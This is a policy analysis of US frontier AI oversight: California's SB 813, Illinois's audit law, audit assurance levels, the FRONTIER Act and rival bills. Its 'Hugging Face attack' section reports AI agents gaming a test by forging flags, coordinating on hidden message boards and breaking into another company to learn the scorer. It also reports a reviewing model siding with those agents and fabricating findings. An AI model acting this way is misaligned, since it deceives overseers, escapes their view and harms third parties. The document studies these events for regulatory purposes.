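The March version offered developers the most protection. If a model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have defended itself in court by showing that the model was certified at the time. The May version would have let the injured person challenge the developer with evidence that it had been careless. But the company would have held much of that evidence, so even this weaker protection was valuable to developers.

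McNerney may have dropped the presumption of reasonable care to get the bill moving again. According to LegiScan, the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back in May 2025, when it still contained the presumption, and the bill moved again only after he removed it in January 2026. The committee reviews what bills would cost the state, so it may have had other objections.

Removing the legal protection took away the main reason for a developer to volunteer. The case for removing it was still good while nobody agreed on how to test a frontier model, because a weak certificate could have defeated a strong legal claim. The final law neither makes companies buy regulation, as Clark and Hadfield wanted governments to do, nor offers them an incentive, as the early SB 813 did.

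In the June version, the new commission would have had seven members and published two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis suggested giving the commission more staff or having working groups draft the standards. McNerney's amendments of August 24 dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, which must convene working groups.

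SB 813's companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have set up a state register of AI auditors. For a time, SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 became law. Under the June text of SB 813, the state would have decided when to suspend a registered auditor, considering conflicts of interest, false statements in reports and poor records. Amendments later that summer removed the link between the bills. SB 813 as signed sets rules only for IVOs, so other auditors can work in California without meeting them.

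The Chamber and three technology trade groups had opposed AB 1405, calling the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal responsibility for misconduct. According to the committee's analysis, several bills would have required AI audits in California, but none had yet become law, for lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. Legislators hesitate to require audits that few firms can do, but few firms will train auditors until someone has to hire them.

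The Senate first passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, and the Assembly passed the amended bill by 67 to 6 on August 30. The Senate agreed to the changes the same day. LegiScan's history gives that vote as 37 to 0 and its roll call as 39 to 0, probably because two senators added their votes afterwards. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9.

### What the signed law does

By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish how to apply to become an IVO, the criteria for choosing one and the procedure for removing one. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, so California may have none on that date.

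The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rule does not stop the developer from hiring a different IVO the next year, which had been the main concern.

Each IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to report its findings. The law states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A company could therefore hire one privately and publicise the result only if it is good.

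Sen. Jerry McNerney described SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He also said it carries out a main recommendation of the expert group Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The second claim is partly true. The group wanted ways to verify what companies say, and SB 813 should improve the quality of verifiers, but it doesn't guarantee that they will check companies' claims.

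### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, an obligation that California left out. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Developers must give the auditor access to any material reasonably necessary for the audit.

According to the Assembly committee's account of the bill as Illinois legislators passed it, the auditor's report must:

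- state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law
- explain any important failures and recommend improvements
- assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible have enough authority
- describe the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest
- name the people who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature.

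The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can obtain the report. The public gets a summary from the developer.

Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues found that those for frontier AI were only beginning to develop, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both comply with the law. The audit also mainly tests compliance, so a developer with a modest safety framework could pass easily. The review of internal controls is more demanding, because it may reveal that nobody in the company had the power to stop a release.

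California's criteria for IVOs are due just as Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, so a developer that wanted its Illinois audit to be credible could hire an auditor that California had approved. Congress is also considering bills that would require audits by federally licensed verifiers.

### What an audit would examine

The most detailed plan for these audits comes from a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched it in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI campaigns for outside audits and works on standards for them. At its launch, it published *Frontier AI Auditing*, written with researchers from many other organisations.

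Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, not just one model. An audit along the lines they describe would go roughly as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the risks to cover and how deep the audit will go. The risks include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, theft of model weights, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
2. The auditor lists the company's models, including unreleased ones, and finds out how it uses its computer chips. Computing that nobody can account for might point to a training run that the company left out.
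3. The auditor tests the models with its own private questions, switches off their filters to see what they can do, and repeats some of the company's tests. It also looks for signs that a model is hiding its abilities.
4. The auditor compares release checklists and records of warnings with what employees say in interviews. A written rule that a safety team can delay a release means little if its members say that managers always overrule them.
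5. The company can correct factual errors in the draft but cannot choose the conclusion. The board gets the full report, regulators may get it too, and the public gets a shorter version.
6. The auditor watches for changes that would make its findings out of date, such as giving a model access to a new tool.

Auditing the whole company costs more, but Brundage and colleagues argue that a narrower audit can be accurate and still mislead. An auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is safe while its engineers use a more dangerous model internally. The auditor might also test each part of a system separately and miss what the parts can do together.

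They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit:

| Level | Length | Access | What it can establish | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Some errors in claims about one system | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | Test logs, computing records, some model internals, interviews across the company | More errors, including some in how the company is run | During 2026 |
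| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and power to examine any concern | Subtle errors and some deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and decisions | That the company is not hiding anything important | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models to be one of the first AAL-1 audits.

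The lower levels partly depend on the company being honest. An AI company could show the auditor a safer version of its model than the one its customers use. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. At AAL-2 the auditor can compare the outputs of the two versions to check that they match. AAL-4 would be thorough enough for governments to rely on in a treaty, but no company or auditor yet knows how to do it.

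### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that the trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break into the target program. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of its target programs.

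These agents looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and reject flags obtained that way, a check that OpenAI had apparently never built. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

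About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the research model as a prototype that the company did not intend to release.

An audit of OpenAI's public products would probably have missed this danger. An AAL-2 audit might have found it, because the auditor would have asked about earlier incidents and OpenAI had some to report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs of trouble before the attack. Wijk and colleagues note that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A yearly audit could still have come too late, which is a good argument for continuous monitoring.

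### What OpenAI let the investigators see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. Outsiders rarely get this much access to a company's internal models.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed to seven questions, including one it had requested. The questions covered what the agents did, why they did it, and whether the test had contributed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. A regulator would probably have started with those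 topics.

The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could also delete any non-public information from their report. The private version had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report said so.

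OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check some of its other findings. This was more outside scrutiny than the law required, but OpenAI decided who would examine each part of the incident.

In July, METR had published its view of what a proper investigation should involve. According to The Decoder, the investigation would cover how training had produced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The work at OpenAI fell well short of that standard, but it was still valuable because the public would otherwise have known much less about how the agents cooperated.

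### Cost and independence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents. They used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI supplied for free.

That is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 classes as a large developer, so the cost is a weak argument against requiring audits. But it is a lot for an auditor. AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched, according to The Decoder, and computing on this scale for a single incident would use more than 5% of that. An independent auditor needs money for computing as well as salaries, and a law that makes the developer pay for both would cost the developer little by the industry's standards.

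METR did not accept a fee, but the free credits still made it dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI had to raise its limits on how fast the investigators could use the model and switch off safety filters that had interfered with their analysis. OpenAI could have slowed the work by refusing either request.

The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and often took the side of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they said they could not be sure they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a useful check. OpenAI might not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but the investigators could perhaps have run an open model on OpenAI's own computers.

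Auditors' reliance on companies for access may matter even more than their reliance on them for money. METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that these concerns had affected its judgement during editing and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. Refusing fees cannot solve this problem, but a legal right of access like the one in Illinois would help, because an auditor could then annoy a company without losing future access.

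### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's position on outside scrutiny has become firmer. In 2024 it expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but thought governments and companies should experiment first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models.

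Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for a law, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. It is still unclear how far either company has carried out its promise.

The Hugging Face investigation shows what embedding could add. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much larger set on the third visit, which led them to revise their report substantially. An embedded evaluator could have searched the records from the start and might have noticed the message boards in May.

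Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months can also come to share their outlook, or hope for a job there. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would make sense for embedded evaluators too. A company's promise to admit evaluators is much weaker if the company can choose them, edit what they publish and remove them. A law could let a regulator appoint the evaluators and receive their reports directly.

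### How many auditors there are

Qualified auditors are hard to count because there is no agreed standard for what qualifies them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an accreditation programme. They found that most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary customers, and that only a few had early access or saw confidential information.

At a reasonable guess, no more than about ten private organisations have examined a frontier developer's models or safety work using confidential information. Most of them are small. METR and Redwood sent three people to investigate one of the most serious incidents the industry had seen, and The Decoder reported that AVERI was trying to raise enough money for a staff of 14. The number of people outside government and the AI companies who could lead an AAL-2 audit is probably in the dozens.

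If eight developers each needed ten auditors for half the year, the work would occupy 40 people full-time, fewer than half as many as UK AISI's technical staff. But those 40 people would need to understand model training, computer security, biology and how companies make decisions, and AI developers can offer many of them far higher salaries. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists from other firms.

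Established testing and accounting firms could hire faster than the non-profits can. An employee of UL Solutions, a large product-testing company, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Such firms know how to manage conflicts of interest and keep clients' secrets, but most would have to learn how to test a frontier model. The Illinois requirement gives them a reason to learn, since at least a few wealthy developers will need an auditor every year from 2028.

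## June to November 2026: the bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft federal law that combined the states' disclosure rules with mandatory outside assessment. The draft became the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed frontier AI bill in Congress. Other members wanted to give the government a quicker way to stop a dangerous model, make AI companies apply for a charter, or ban superintelligence altogether. None of these proposals had become law by the end of November.

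### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also covered job training, cybersecurity and research. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, built from the June text's frontier provisions. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names two more Republicans and two more Democrats who joined them.

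The sponsors changed the draft considerably in seven weeks, but the FRONTIER Act kept its threshold of 10^26 operations, its public safety frameworks and its outside audits. The bill also kept the licensed private verifiers, or IVOs, and the standard they would apply, and it still let state attorneys general help enforce the law.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the system | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no budget specified |
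| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Emergency orders | No section on them | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating model development | Laws on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
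| End of preemption | After three years | None |

### Which developers would owe what

Any company that trains a model above the threshold would have to publish a report when it releases the model. It would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

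A "large" developer would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with Commerce and normally report every three months on the risks of using its models internally. A "very large" developer would have to keep an IVO as well.

Both of these tiers depend on revenue and on spending on AI development, counted together with the company's affiliates over the previous 36 months. The large tier starts above $50 million in revenue and at $1 billion in spending. Three invented companies, all above 10^26 operations, show how the tests work:

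| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $12 billion | Very large |
| B | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Large |
| C | $40 million | $2 billion | Neither |

If these were annual figures, Company C would pass $50 million in its second year and become a large developer. After three years, Company B would have $6 billion in revenue, enough for the top tier, but its $4.5 billion in spending would keep it out. The bill applies the tests on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company could move up partway through a financial year.

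As Company C shows, a laboratory could spend $2 billion on AI, sell almost nothing and need neither a framework nor an audit. The bill covers only companies that meet both the spending test and the revenue test, so the spending test can only exempt companies that the revenue test would otherwise cover. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix this. The Under Secretary could not fix it by regulation, because the bill lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

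### Frameworks, audits and assessments

The framework would cover much the same subjects as California's. The main difference is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for it, so a company could no longer comply by following a weak plan of its own.

The yearly audit would check whether the company had followed its framework. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, but the company could stop the auditor from taking notes or removing material. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The company would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

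An IVO would ask the harder question of whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough. It would work continuously and report at least every six months, sending each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. This would prevent the developer from negotiating over the findings before the government saw them. The steps after that are:

1. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections.
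2. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. The developer sends Commerce a response that includes this opinion, no later than 30 days after it received the original report.

If new information invalidated a favourable finding, the IVO would have to file another report within seven days. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

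The bill also gives IVOs a reason to be strict, which partly offsets the temptation to please a client. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate recommendation. But the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Losing a licence would therefore be the main penalty for a careless assessment.

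A developer could receive a bad assessment and still release its model. The bill penalises a developer that fails to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its report, but contains no clear duty to carry out its recommendations. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that companies would decide whether to release risky systems despite having a strong incentive to do so. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act on gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

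The incident rules improve on the state laws. Loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The June draft went further and included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. Taken literally, this could have required a report every time a user persuaded a chatbot to comply with a request it had refused.

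### Could an assessor apply the benchmark?

IVOs would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The House text defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion, and one assessor estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will help someone cause a pandemic that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. A second assessor puts the chance at 1 in 100, which raises the expected damage to $100 billion, and the model fails. Both assessors could follow the law carefully and still reach opposite conclusions, because there is too little data on AI-assisted pandemics to show whose estimate is right.

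The benefits are also hard to measure. If existing models already provide $48 billion of the $50 billion, the new one adds only $2 billion and fails even on the first assessor's estimate. The bill does not specify whether to count the total benefit or only the added benefit. It could also allow a popular model to be more dangerous than an obscure one, although the people at risk may not be the people who benefit.

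Comparing totals can also let a company skip cheap precautions. Suppose the first assessor is right, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would remove nine-tenths of the danger. It would prevent $9 billion in expected damage, yet the model passes without it. American negligence law has a better test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. The test is whether a precaution would cost less than the expected harm from leaving it out.

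An assessor could still use the benchmark in extreme cases, such as a company that leaves the weights of a model with dangerous biological skills almost unprotected. For other cases, the Under Secretary would have to turn it into a more definite standard. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers do not have to estimate the social value of each flight. Regulators lack the failure data to copy that method for frontier AI, but regulations could list the safeguards a model needs once it shows a particular capability. An IVO could check for those safeguards without first putting a value on the model.

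### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover the whole model or only some users or purposes.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too close. If both sides used all the time available, the case would go like this:

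| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, after showing that adequate evidence supports the order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it for up to 90 more days |

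A final order would need a written finding, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review a final order, and the company could then appeal. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a standard that gives the Secretary considerable leeway.

A company could not normally challenge a provisional order in court before the final order, though it could still argue that the law was unconstitutional. It could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge considered the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the company might never get a ruling on it. The bill limits this harm by barring a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

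The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A Secretary could therefore argue that a risk is present today even if the harm might be years away. A court might reject that reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant, but the drafters could avoid the argument by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

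The emergency order would also apply to later versions of the model and, normally, to new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer and people working with it, but not someone who had independently downloaded open weights before the order, so it would do little to contain an open model.

The bill would bar every other federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to repeat the improvised use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, but an official could still do so by giving a different reason for the restriction.

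### What a breach would cost

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines are up to $1 million per violation for each day it lasts. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), has higher fines. The table compares the maximum fine for a single 30-day violation with the EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover.

| Law or bill | Breach | Maximum |
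|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Ordinary duty, such as the yearly audit | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency order | $300 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ordinary duty | $60 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency order | $600 million |
| EU AI Act | Duty of a general-purpose model developer | $600 million |

A $30 million fine for a month without an auditor would be small for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much in about 13 hours. The company would have to break the rule for 600 days before the fine matched the EU's maximum. Company A in the earlier example is smaller, because its $20 billion was a three-year total. If it earned the money evenly, its maximum EU fine would be about $200 million, still nearly seven times the American fine for a month.

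Fines for defying an emergency order are much closer to the European level. Under the FRONTIER Act, people who wilfully violate such an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which would probably worry executives more than a fine on their company.

### Objections to the bill

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office published his praise in *What They're Saying* alongside that of other supporters, several of whom still wanted changes. AVERI asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

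The timetable supports AVERI's request. The bill's preemption clause has no delay, so state laws would lose their force as soon as the bill became law. But large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after Commerce had licensed one that could take on a client. The licensing rules alone could take 180 days, so the IVO requirement would probably start at least 18 months after enactment. Until then, some of the largest AI companies would have fewer legal duties than they do now.

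Preemption was also the main complaint about the June draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill displaces fewer kinds of state law, but does so permanently. The draft's preemption would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), so Congress would at least have had to reconsider it.

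The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the sponsors were targeting the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause could also displace other laws, because it protects the developers of all AI models, including developers too small to have duties under the bill. ARI feared that it might displace laws on AI products that endanger patients or consumers. The bill preserves general consumer laws and state rules for people who use AI, but its description of incident reporting covers any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A state that required the developer of a medical AI model to report dangerous failures could face a lawsuit, so ARI's concern is reasonable.

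ARI also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. That is slightly overstated, since the bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, points out the real gap, which is that an employee could lose their job for using this channel. The sponsors may have left out the June draft's job protections to keep the bill within the committees that handle commerce and science. Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee in 2025. State protections would probably survive, because the preemption clause concerns what companies disclose, not how they treat their staff.

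The new Under Secretary would write the rules, license the IVOs and receive the incident reports, but the bill creates the office only in a line among its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote. The bill authorises no budget for the office, apart from registration fees, and no special salaries to attract engineers. The June draft had offered both to CAISI and would have raised its budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. Congress could provide money separately, but the new office would have to write three sets of complex rules within 180 days and would probably miss that deadline.

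### Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI Act

After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, asked for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trahan went further on November 19 and published an outline of a revised bill. It would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, a change that *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes as "floor preemption".

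Under the outline, the government would also assign evaluators to developers and issue corrective orders. Assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing lenient ones, a problem that random assignment helped solve in Gujarat. Corrective orders could address Fathom's objection if the final text lets officials use them before a disaster is close.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan considers a better target for regulation than computing power. Obernolte had not agreed to the revisions, and by the end of November Trahan had not published the full text.

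A federal floor would answer the main objection to the bill, but courts would have to decide which state laws are more protective. For example, California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline, but a future California rule might require more detail in each report. Judges would therefore need to compare individual provisions rather than whole laws, and Congress could avoid years of litigation by saying so in the bill.

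Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced their own plan on the same day as Trahan. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as an outline rather than a finished bill. The three call it the SAFE AI Act, but it is separate from Senator Mark Warner's proposal of the same name. Beyer co-chairs a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members, which hopes to help write and advance AI bills.

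### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In June Anthropic published a framework for federal regulation, and by early November it had shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises both. The framework would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. It could therefore cover a laboratory like Company C on spending alone, if the laboratory spent enough in a single year.

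The draft bill resembles the FRONTIER Act in most other ways. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, and outside evaluators registered with Commerce would review them regularly. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and override some state laws.

On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined stronger rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he wanted risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, evaluators embedded in each company, and government power to block models found unsafe in testing. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

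The waiting period is his most original idea. It would let a company sell a new model while evaluators examined what the model might do in AI research. It would be hard to enforce, because engineers use the same model for ordinary programming and for building its successor, and an outsider could not easily tell the two apart. The rule would therefore work only with embedded evaluators. The waiting period would also achieve little if the company did no useful testing during it.

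OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, after warning senators in 2025 against rules that would slow American AI. It has recently backed measures such as outside reviews, Illinois's annual audit and monitoring during training, none of which would let an official block a release. These measures give some idea of what it would accept.

### Who could stop a model, and on what proof

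| Proposal | Who would decide | Grounds for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A reported incident outside structured testing |
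| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA), under rules written by Commerce | A developer's failure to follow the NSA's recommendations |

Suppose a company discovers that its unreleased model can shut down hospital networks and has started to evade the company's controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend even internal use that day. Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a judge first. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but would have to understand technical evidence very quickly. The draft would also limit the grounds for suspension to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, so the government might not be able to suspend a model that helped with a nerve agent.

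A judge would protect against an official who wanted to punish a company or help its competitor. That concern is plausible. In November House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had influenced his decisions on chip exports. The investigation had not established that they did. A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary act at once but require a judge to review the order within a few days.

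The Kill Switch Act would probably not help with the hospital example. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that a company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so it might escape coverage when its risks are least understood, unless officials treated a product such as ChatGPT as one continuing system.

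The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it, the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test, and most of the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's systems. Amending the bill to cover any test in which a model reaches someone else's network would be safer.

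Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, and an agent could do a great deal of damage in that time. The bill's most useful requirement may be that companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, because they could do so before receiving any order.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. MeriTalk reports that the bill would give the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, 30 days to review a model before its release, with the option of another 30. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, and resubmit the model after a substantial change.

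This is close to a licence, except that a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The deadline would protect companies from endless review, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the NSA lacked the staff to finish in time. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about secret intelligence on foreign hackers or weapons programmes, but an IVO could examine how a company is run, which the NSA's review of a model might miss. In the hospital example, the NSA would probably find the danger before release but could not stop the developer from using the model internally.

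Schiff's MONITOR Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also have the government review models before release. Congress could combine one of these reviews with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. The review could catch some dangers before people download a model's weights, which an order cannot recall, and the orders could address dangers the review missed.

### Charters and a ban on superintelligence

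Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, released on October 1, would change who owns and runs AI companies as well as how they test models. Broadband Breakfast reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies and supervise companies of all sizes. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release.

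A chartered company could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both. It could not operate a search engine or social network. Its board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a safety specialist, and its executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

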